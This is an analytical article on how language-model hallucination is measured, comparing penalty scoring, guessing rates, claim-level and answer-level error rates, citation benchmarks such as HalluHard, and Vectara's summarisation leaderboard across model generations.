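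"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers, as examiners have done in India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The formula makes guessing pay only above the threshold. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

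*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is greater than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point and a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy, where any guess is worth making. (For a threshold of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

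Applying this scoring to the PersonQA results gives the following points per hundred questions:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | −40 | −108 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −97 | −238 | −396 |

The newer o3 scores higher than o1 if wrong answers carry no penalty, and o1 scores higher at every other threshold in the table. They tie at a penalty of 12/17, or about 0.71, because o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. This penalty corresponds to a threshold of 12/29, or about 0.41, which is the share of right answers among the 29 extra questions that o3 attempted. Someone who accepts answers with a 40% chance of being correct should prefer o3, and anyone more demanding should prefer o1. On SimpleQA, the tie falls at a threshold of only about 0.22.

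For most purposes, 0.41 is a low threshold. A person brainstorming leads to check might accept it, but a journalist writing a profile of someone wouldn't. So for most users, o3 was a step backwards on factual questions about people, at least when it works from memory.

The table also shows o3 ahead of o4-mini at every threshold, because o3 had more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Penalty scoring can never rank a model below another that does worse on both counts, but the guessing rate can, and it ranked o3 below o4-mini.

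Scoring old results this way is imperfect because OpenAI's researchers want the threshold stated in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. Nothing suggests that o1 or o3 received such an instruction on PersonQA. With a stated penalty of 9, o3 might have abstained much more. The table measures the models' default behavior, not how well they could have separated what they knew from what they didn't.

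The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers say the ideal penalty would match the real harm of an error, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that stating the threshold openly matters more than getting it exactly right. If it stays hidden, they say, no single model will be best in general, because some will suit cautious users and others will suit people who always want an answer. This seems right, so a claim like "the new model hallucinates more" is incomplete without an explanation of how the tester scored abstentions.

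### Abstention across model generations

The drop in abstentions from o1 to o3 had a precedent. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) compared earlier and later models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more training to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions but gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People checking the answers often missed errors on the difficult questions. The tasks included sums and anagrams as well as geography and science, so the study didn't test only factual recall, and its newest models are now several generations old.

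That trend hasn't continued steadily. On SimpleQA, the abstention rate rose from 1% for o4-mini to 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini within a few months. The newer model was slightly less accurate but gave far fewer wrong answers, the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found.

AA-Omniscience has a longer series of results, with models from several companies. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is equivalent to penalty scoring with a threshold of 0.5. In the first results, published in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the score but note that no real model behaved that way, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

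Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model so far, at 57%, and a "hallucination rate" of 86%, by which it meant the guessing rate. The guessing rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Since GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, the 86% cannot mean that it got most of them wrong, though many readers will have understood it that way.

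The published figures are enough to calculate the other rates. The table counts partially correct answers as abstentions, which slightly overstates the error rate on attempted questions.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Error rate on all questions | Error rate on attempts | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
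| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the guessing rate rose from 81% to 86%, while the error rate on all questions fell from 49% to 37% and the error rate on attempts fell from 56% to 39%. This is a real case of the reversal that the invented example in the first section described. GPT-5.5 gives fewer false answers than GPT-5, and a reader who sees only the guessing rate would conclude that OpenAI's models are getting worse. (OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinated claims from GPT-5.5 Instant on users' prompts.)

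Fresher training data is unlikely to explain the improvement, because fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the net scores hardly changed when Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each.

The 86% guessing rate still points to a real fault. Every model in this test is explicitly told to abstain rather than risk a wrong answer, but GPT-5.5 didn't do so on most of the questions it couldn't answer. It abstained, or gave a partial answer, on only about 6% of all questions. The model improved by answering more questions correctly, but it still rarely abstained when it couldn't. For questions it is unlikely to answer correctly, such as those about a minor local politician or an obscure software library, the guessing rate may be the better guide to how it will respond.

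Claude 4.5 Haiku has the opposite profile. Jackson and colleagues call it more reliable than models of similar accuracy because its guessing rate is only 26%. They reasonably suggest that such models may work well with search tools, since a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can look it up. Without search, though, the answers Haiku does give are about as unreliable as GPT-5's, since both models are wrong on more than half of the questions they attempt.

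Anthropic's larger models show no steady trend in the guessing rate. It was about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post that used the leaderboard's figures, gives 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of around 57%. Over the whole period, the error rate on all questions fell from 31% to 12%, even though the guessing rate ended higher than it started.

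The same post announced that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model with a guessing rate of 28%. It correctly explains that the rate covers only questions the model couldn't answer, but the slogan omits this condition. The ratio of two models' guessing rates matches the ratio of their wrong answers only when both get the same share of questions right. GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions. For GLM-5.2 to be wrong on a third as many, it would have to get about 56% right, almost matching the most accurate model on the April leaderboard. If it got 20% right, it would be wrong on about 22%, and GPT-5.5 would have given about 1.7 times as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 gives more wrong answers whatever GLM-5.2's accuracy, because GLM-5.2 can't be wrong on more than 28% of the questions.

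Google's models moved most clearly towards abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a guessing rate of 50% in April, while Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on the current leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's overall gains partly to lower hallucination. Between late 2025 and late 2026, OpenAI's guessing rate rose slightly from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 while Google's fell sharply, so the trend in newer models depends on the developer.

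### New questions and new graders

The last row of the table comes from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on October 27. This version has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis dropped the easy questions and the 600 it had previously made public, added new questions, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

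The change was small for most models. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points but a median of only 0.6, which suggests that a few models' scores fell sharply. Changes of this size are far too small to explain the rise in the best net score from about 5 in November 2025 to 67 a year later, so the upward trend holds, although its exact size is uncertain.

Removing easy questions affects the three rates differently, however. On a hundred questions, GPT-5.5 got about 57 right and 37 wrong, and left 6 unanswered. If the tester removes 20 of the questions it got right, the error rate rises from 37% to 46% on all questions and from 39% to 50% on attempts. The guessing rate stays at 86% because its calculation doesn't include correct answers. This is a good argument for publishing the guessing rate, since testers regularly retire easy questions as models improve, and a rate that excludes those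 questions is easier to follow from one version to the next.

The grader changed too. Jackson and colleagues originally used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. By the summer of 2026 the grader was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and on August 6 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It changed the graders of two other benchmarks at the same time, and reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index. That index combines many tests, so scores on AA-Omniscience alone could have shifted somewhat more. But the choice of grader probably matters less here than for long answers, because a short answer such as a date or a number leaves little to interpret.

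The lowest guessing rate on the leaderboard is a poor measure of progress. Artificial Analysis listed xAI's Grok 4.20 as the lowest in an April snapshot, at 17%, and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as the lowest by June, at 1%. The lowest rate is now 4%. These changes reflect only which cautious models were on the list and which questions they faced, but on a graph they would look as if hallucination had almost vanished in the spring and then quadrupled.

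### What a 4.2% hallucination rate means

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the current record holder, isn't a small model with little knowledge. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked it first on AA-Omniscience in late October, when Google had released it only to selected users. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives its rate as 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly.

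The article describes this as a model "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions", which reads as though 4.2% of all its answers were false. The figure is a guessing rate, so it applies only to the questions that Carbon didn't answer correctly. If those were at most 55% of the total, Carbon gave a false answer to no more than about 2.3% of all questions. The article makes the same mistake when it says that the best of 25 models, a version of Grok, hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. This figure also comes from AA-Omniscience, so the share of all questions that Grok answered falsely must be lower. Voss then compares these numbers with error rates for summaries, which have a different denominator.

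Carbon's error rate is low however it is calculated. Even with only 45% of the questions right, its error rate on attempted questions would be about 5%. But it leaves many questions unanswered that a model that attempts more answers would get right.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers more often, getting 79% of questions right and about 12% wrong. Penalty scoring can show which users should prefer which model, but Carbon's accuracy at the setting with the 4% rate has to be estimated. It should be at least 45%, based on Voss's description, and at most about 65%, because a higher figure would have put its net score in the top three on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and those are all versions of Fable 5.2. Carbon scores higher than Fable once the confidence threshold passes 0.78 if its accuracy is 45%, or about 0.56 if its accuracy is 65%. Carbon is therefore the better choice for users who need to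 be 90% sure of an answer, and Fable for those who only need it to be probably right.

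## False claims and citations in long answers

A short factual question has a single answer to mark, but a biography or an explanation of a medical treatment may contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. Testers therefore usually split a long answer into separate claims and check each one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a typical procedure. OpenAI took prompts from the public benchmarks LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of objects or concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. For each answer, one copy of o3 listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Other copies each received a batch of ten claims along with the prompt and the full answer, searched the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

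The measured error rate depends on how a grader splits the text into claims. Suppose only the date is wrong in the sentence "The two-lane steel bridge opened in 1941". The error rate is 100% if the grader treats the sentence as one claim, but 33% if the grader counts the number of lanes, the material and the date as separate claims.

How a checker searches for evidence also matters. Many researchers use SAFE, a checking program from the LongFact project that reads only the short excerpts a Google search returns. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table or footnote that the excerpt leaves out. SAFE can also accept a false claim because an ambiguous excerpt seems to confirm it.

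### Claim-level and answer-level rates

Once a grader has marked the claims, a tester can report the claim-level rate, which is false claims divided by all claims, or the answer-level rate, which is the share of answers with at least one false claim. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims is free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it contains at least one false claim is therefore

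1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This chance grows quickly with the number of claims, so a model can become more accurate and still produce more answers with an error in them:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim is false | 5% | 4% |
| Claims per answer | 10 | 20 |
| Correct claims per answer | 9.5 | 19.2 |
| False claims per answer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 40% | 56% |

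With 12 claims per answer, the newer model would still have a slightly lower answer-level rate than the older one, but with 13 or more, its rate would be higher. The claim-level rate is more useful to a student who looks up one fact in an answer, while the answer-level rate matters more to a lawyer who files the whole answer with a court, because a single false statement can cause trouble.

Real errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong, so many false claims can fall in one answer while others have none. Among 100 answers with ten claims each, a claim-level rate of 5% means 50 false claims. These could all be in 5 answers or spread over 50, so the answer-level rate could be anything from 5% to 50%. Calculating either rate from the other requires knowing how the errors cluster.

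### OpenAI's tests on realistic prompts

For GPT-5, OpenAI also used prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, so the results should be closer to everyday use than those from LongFact or SimpleQA. A language model with web access checked the answers for minor and major factual errors. Human reviewers agreed with this grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI found that where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is a lot when the error rates are around 5% or 10%. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the exact rates, since the same grader marked them all.

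The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card shows the results with web search on. OpenAI presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
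| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both rates fell from each older model to its successor. Although o3 did poorly on PersonQA, it made about the same share of false claims here as GPT-4o.

The claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the answer-level rate covers only major ones. This helps explain why gpt-5-thinking's two rates are almost equal. With about 7.5 claims per answer and 4.5% of them false, the formula predicts that 29% of answers would contain an error, but only 4.8% contained a major one. Clustering may also account for some of the gap.

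gpt-5-main made about 38% fewer false claims per answer than GPT-4o, partly because its answers were shorter and contained fewer claims. The share of its claims that were false was 26% lower. Length explains much less of the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, whose answers contained nearly as many correct claims as o3's.

### GPT-5.1 and an apparent reversal

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.2 Thinking with its two predecessors, again on representative prompts. The card presents the results in charts, and Lyubimova gives the numbers in an article about it. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), adds figures from the news site Mashable, apparently for the same models without web search.

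| Model | False claims, with search | Answers with a major error, with search | "Hallucination rate", without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate fell by about a quarter without search but rose on both measures with it. The last column probably counts answers rather than claims, because the same post gives GPT-5.2's rate with search as 5.8%, which matches the answer-level figure and not the claim-level 0.8%. If so, the last two columns use the same unit, and they show that GPT-5.1 made major errors in fewer answers than GPT-5 without search but in more answers with it.

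The rise from 7.3% to 8.8% is small enough that chance might explain it. Lyubimova mentions thousands of prompts, and the difference would be within the usual margin of error with 2,000 but outside it with 5,000. Comparing figures from the wrong columns would be a much bigger mistake. For example, comparing GPT-5's 16.8% with GPT-5.1's 1.5% would wrongly suggest an elevenfold improvement.

How much GPT-5.2 improved depends on which earlier model it is compared with. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* announced that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the rate fell from 8.8% to 6.2%, with search on and reasoning at its highest setting. The card gives GPT-5.2 a slightly lower rate of 5.8%, perhaps because of different settings. But GPT-5.1 had the worst results with search of the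 three models, and the card's figures show a fall of only about 21% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. In the card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 with its predecessors and described it as "on par with (or slightly better)".

The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards can't be joined into one series either. Both include results for GPT-5 Thinking. In the August card, 4.5% of its claims were false and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. In the December card, the figures for nominally the same model were 1.1% and 7.3%. A graph combining the cards would show the claim-level rate falling by three quarters and the answer-level rate rising by half. Most of the difference must come from changes in the prompts, the grader or how the grader split answers into claims, although OpenAI also notes that it tests the latest versions of older models, which may have changed since launch.

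### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6

OpenAI announced further improvements for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as relative reductions on prompts about high-stakes subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used a different test, built from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test measures how often a model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged.

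OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. It cautions that it expects the absolute error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use, because the prompts come from cases that had already gone wrong.

Choosing prompts this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong, and 6 of those questions are the same. On a test of the older model's 10 failures, the older model would have an error rate of 100% and the newer one 60%, even though they are equally reliable overall. OpenAI says only that the flagged conversations came from "prior models", so it's hard to tell how much this affected the comparison with Sol. This effect wouldn't explain why the improvement was largest at low reasoning settings, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real.

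Within each of these three cards, the newest model did better than the one before it, and only GPT-5.1 did clearly worse than its predecessor. This suggests that error rates on realistic prompts are falling, but the tests changed, so it is impossible to say how far the rates have fallen since GPT-5.

### HalluHard

HalluHard measures whether the source that a model cites for a claim supports it, while OpenAI's tests measure whether the claim is true. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

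In the three text fields, the grader extracts claims that have a citation, finds the cited work and reads the relevant parts of the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the work doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cited the paper that introduced it. But according to that paper, SimpleQA's answers must not change over time, so the citation didn't support the claim.

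This measure differs from a count of false statements because it treats a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination and leaves out false claims that have no source.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks them for invented software, such as a package that doesn't exist or a function that a real package doesn't contain. A single invention makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. The benchmark's headline figure therefore averages three claim-level rates and one answer-level rate.

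| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but that average hides differences between fields. The rate fell by about two thirds in research and medicine and rose slightly in programming. The average also hides much of the gap between the two models with search. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate is 8 points higher than Claude's overall, but 15 points higher in the three claim-level fields, where the models average 46% and 31%.

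Even at a claim-level error rate of 31%, few long answers would be free of errors. If the errors were independent, an answer with only five cited claims would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one error.

GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a claim-level rate of 0.8% in OpenAI's test and 46% in these three fields. Both figures could be right. OpenAI's prompts represent ordinary use, while Fan and colleagues chose subjects that depend on obscure details. They also require the cited work to support the claim, which is stricter than requiring the claim to be true. A test like OpenAI's is more useful for estimating how often ChatGPT misleads people, while HalluHard is more relevant to researchers who plan to rely on ChatGPT's citations.

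The HalluHard rates have a fair margin of error. To save money, Fan and colleagues graded conversations from only 100 of the 250 questions in each text field, and at most five claims per answer. They also compared the grader with two postgraduate students on about 120 claims from research answers. The grader agreed with the students' joint verdict 97% of the time on whether the reference was right, and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The second figure is better than SAFE's 82% on the same check, but with this much disagreement, differences of a few points between models may not mean much.

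Larger differences should be reliable, and they show lower rates for newer models. Without search or extended reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. All of these models date from 2025, so the 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 is a poor guide to the best models' current rates.

Errors in the longer conversations aren't independent, because a model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. In fields that require citations, the rate rose in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. In programming the rate fell, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

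### Invented references

A reference to a work that doesn't exist is the easiest kind of false claim to disprove, and researchers have measured it since the early days of ChatGPT. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, looked up every work it cited, and found that 55% were fake.

Other early tests gave different rates, partly because they used different counting rules. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) asked models to find the studies that belonged in 11 medical reviews. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 28.6% for GPT-4. But only 13.4% of GPT-4's references matched studies in the original reviews, so more than half were neither hallucinated nor among the studies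 it was asked to find.

According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o. It still got 39% wrong, almost the same as GPT-3.5's rate in the medical test. GPT-5 may still have improved on GPT-3.5, because the tasks differ and a "muddled" citation may have just one wrong detail, which Chelli would not have counted as a hallucination.

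The best way to avoid this problem is to repeat an old test on new models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They gave recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same prompts that Walters and Wilder had used. Fabricated citations had become rare, although some models still produced them.

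Queen and Zou list fabricated citations among the 22 findings that have "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. A finding that began at 55% could expire with a rate as high as 11%, and an individual model could be well above the trend. So the label alone doesn't mean the problem has disappeared. Their statement that the newest models rarely invent citations is stronger evidence.

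The result also depends on the task. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to mention and stick to famous ones. HalluHard's research questions leave less room for this, since half of them come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. On those questions, without search, the reference itself was wrong for 28% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The newer models in the Stanford study are presumably better, but the study's prompts were probably easier too. Queen and Zou themselves class hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software package names as weakened rather than expired.

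Fan and colleagues found something similar in a separate test of 350 short questions. Models often abstained when asked about fictitious papers and artworks. They did worse on real but obscure ones, perhaps because they had been trained on just enough about these works to guess.

A reference to a real work can still mislead readers if the work doesn't support the claim. With search switched on, wrong references on HalluHard's research questions fell to 7% of claims for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the cited work failed to support the claim in 30% and 52% of cases, respectively. As invented references become rarer, a test that checks only whether a work exists will miss a growing share of the remaining citation errors.

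### Court cases and other counts of incidents

Even an exact count of court cases over invented citations couldn't show whether models invent citations more often than before, so news of these cases doesn't refute the Stanford result, though it seems to contradict it. The blog post *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives a rough figure of more than 2,000 court cases with sanctions over AI errors by October.

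A count of court cases involving invented citations doesn't account for how many filings use AI, so it grows when more people use AI to write filings. If 10,000 filings rely on AI in one year and 2% contain an invented citation, there are 200 bad filings. If 100,000 rely on AI the next year and 0.5% contain one, there are 500, so the count rises even though the rate has fallen.

A running total can only go up, so the number of new cases each month would be more informative. But that number still depends on whether lawyers check what the model wrote, whether the other side or the judge notices the error, and whether anyone records the case. Opponents and judges who have read about earlier cases are likely to check citations more carefully. Courts take time, so a ruling published this year may concern a filing written with last year's model.

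The people involved may not be using the best models either. Riana Pfefferkorn analysed a database of these cases for Stanford Law School and found, in a passage quoted by Willison, that people without a lawyer account for most of the US cases. She notes that they depend on free or low-cost tools. We can therefore learn little from tests of the strongest paid models about the citations that reach a judge.

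In academic papers, the number of nonexistent references can be compared with the total number checked. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. That is about 0.13% of all the references checked, but many of those are from earlier years, so the share for 2025 must be higher.

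This is a real rate, but it describes published references rather than the ones that models write. Most authors don't take every reference from a chatbot, and some remove the invented ones before submitting. The share of invented references in papers can therefore rise while models improve, because more authors use them. The increase matters, whatever its cause, to a reader who follows a footnote to a paper that doesn't exist. The repeated test by Queen and Zou is much better evidence about newer models, because it holds the prompts fixed and changes only the model.

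## Statements not supported by a supplied text

HalluHard checks each claim against a source that the model picked. Checking is simpler when the user supplies the text, for example by pasting in an article and asking for a summary, because the grader only has to compare two documents. The grader looks for unfaithful statements, which can still be true, like the one about the steel frame in the bridge summary. A rising rate on this kind of test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes more false statements.

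The best-known figures come from the leaderboard that Vectara has published since 2023. Vectara runs the test as follows:

1. The model receives an article and instructions to summarise it using only the information it contains.
2. HHEM, a classifier trained to detect hallucinations, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 (no support) and 1 (full support).
3. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries with such a score.

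This rate counts whole answers, so a summary with one unsupported word can count as much as one that is mostly invented, and a score of 0.49 counts the same as a score of 0.02.

Models sometimes refuse to summarise an article. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes a separate answer rate, the share of articles the model did summarise. A low hallucination rate can be misleading without the answer rate. For example, if a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses 5 of those 10, its hallucination rate falls from 10% to about 5% (5 of 95 summaries), although it has become no better at summarising.

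Vectara has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells hallucination detection, including HHEM, and a tool for correcting hallucinations. One of its own language models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth in the August 2025 version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*. This is a reason to check how other graders score the same summaries, but not to dismiss the figures, especially since much of the evidence against the classifier also comes from Vectara's researchers.

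### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1, compared with 3.9% for V3, its predecessor without reasoning training.

Vectara also graded the summaries with Google's FACTS method, which asks large language models whether the text supports the summary. It used three such models, in three panels of two. It then graded summaries by two OpenAI models the same way: the ordinary model GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

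| Grader | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's classifier | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Every grader gave R1 a higher hallucination rate than V3, but the gap was more than 10 percentage points with the classifier and between 1.1 and 1.4 points with the panels.

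The classifier's scores show that the gap came from a minority of summaries. The median score was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so a typical summary did about equally well, but R1's scores varied much more. (The published statistics don't entirely fit together. V3's scores reportedly had a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06. No set of scores with those values could have more than about 2.4% below 0.5, yet V3's hallucination rate was 3.9%.)

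Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* examined what R1 added when summarising articles. One 13-word article named the programme *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts, a comedian and a rapper. R1's summary called it "a South Korean television show", which is correct, but the classifier counted this as a hallucination because the article never mentions South Korea. In other summaries, R1 described the film *Rio* as animated and supplied the name COVID-19 where an article gave only case numbers and a date.

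Vectara classed these additions as benign. It suspected that R1 was "overhelping", or adding information that seemed useful despite the instruction to stick to the article. A separate experiment in which V3 received R1's reasoning also suggested that reasoning wasn't the main cause.

To test the idea, Vectara had five people review two summaries of each of 50 articles, one by R1 and one by V3. They marked 46 of the R1 summaries and 19 of the V3 summaries as hallucinated. But the hallucinations were benign in 33 of those R1 summaries and 7 of those V3 summaries, which left 13 from R1 and 12 from V3 with an error that a reader would mind.

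On this evidence, R1's higher rate came almost entirely from true additions. These additions also explain most of the disagreement between the graders. Of R1's 46 hallucinated summaries, 13 (28%) had a non-benign error. Applying that share to R1's 14.3% rate gives about 4%, which is close to what the panels found. Vectara confirmed that language models used as graders tend to miss benign additions. With a simple instruction, they matched the human verdicts on 14% of the R1 summaries, compared with 8% for a grader that approved every summary.

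The sample has serious limits, though. Vectara chose only pairs in which its classifier had flagged one summary and passed the other. Because the classifier flags R1 far more often, the flagged summary must have been R1's in most of these pairs. The counts of 46 and 19 therefore don't estimate how often either model hallucinates in general, and Vectara warns that the selection may have inflated the benign share of R1's errors. The near tie of 13 and 12 is harder to attribute to the selection, which should have made R1 look worse. But with only 50 pairs, Vectara could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models.

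The study also shows that the classifier misses many hallucinations. It agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. Together with the counts above, these figures imply that the classifier passed 40 to 46 of the V3 summaries and that the annotators found a hallucination in 12 to 15 of those, or nearly a third. The share may be lower across all of V3's summaries, because the articles that R1 had trouble with may have been unusually difficult, but 3.9% is probably too low if every unsupported statement counts as a hallucination.

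DeepSeek's later versions no longer showed the gap. On Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, the May version of R1 had a hallucination rate of 7.7% and the March version of V3 had a rate of 8.0%.

### How a change of grader reverses a trend

All the graders showed an increase for DeepSeek's models, though of different sizes, but for OpenAI's models they differed on whether the rate rose or fell. Vectara found that the rate rose from 1.5% for GPT-4o to 2.4% for o1 when measured with its classifier, but fell by about half a percentage point when measured with any of the panels. Someone could therefore cite the same test of the same two models as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more or that they hallucinate less, depending on the grader.

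The panel without GPT-4o showed the same fall as the two that included it, so the fall does not depend on GPT-4o favouring or penalising its own summaries. The agreement among the three panels is still weaker evidence than it seems, because any two of them share a member.

These differences are also small. Half a point is about 5 summaries in a thousand, and the classifier's rise of 0.9 points is about 9. Chance could explain either. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models had become less faithful, which seems right for this pair.

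Replacing one classifier with another can have an even larger effect. The November 2023 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used the first version of HHEM, and the August 2025 version used HHEM-2.1. Several old models appear on both:

| Model | November 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |

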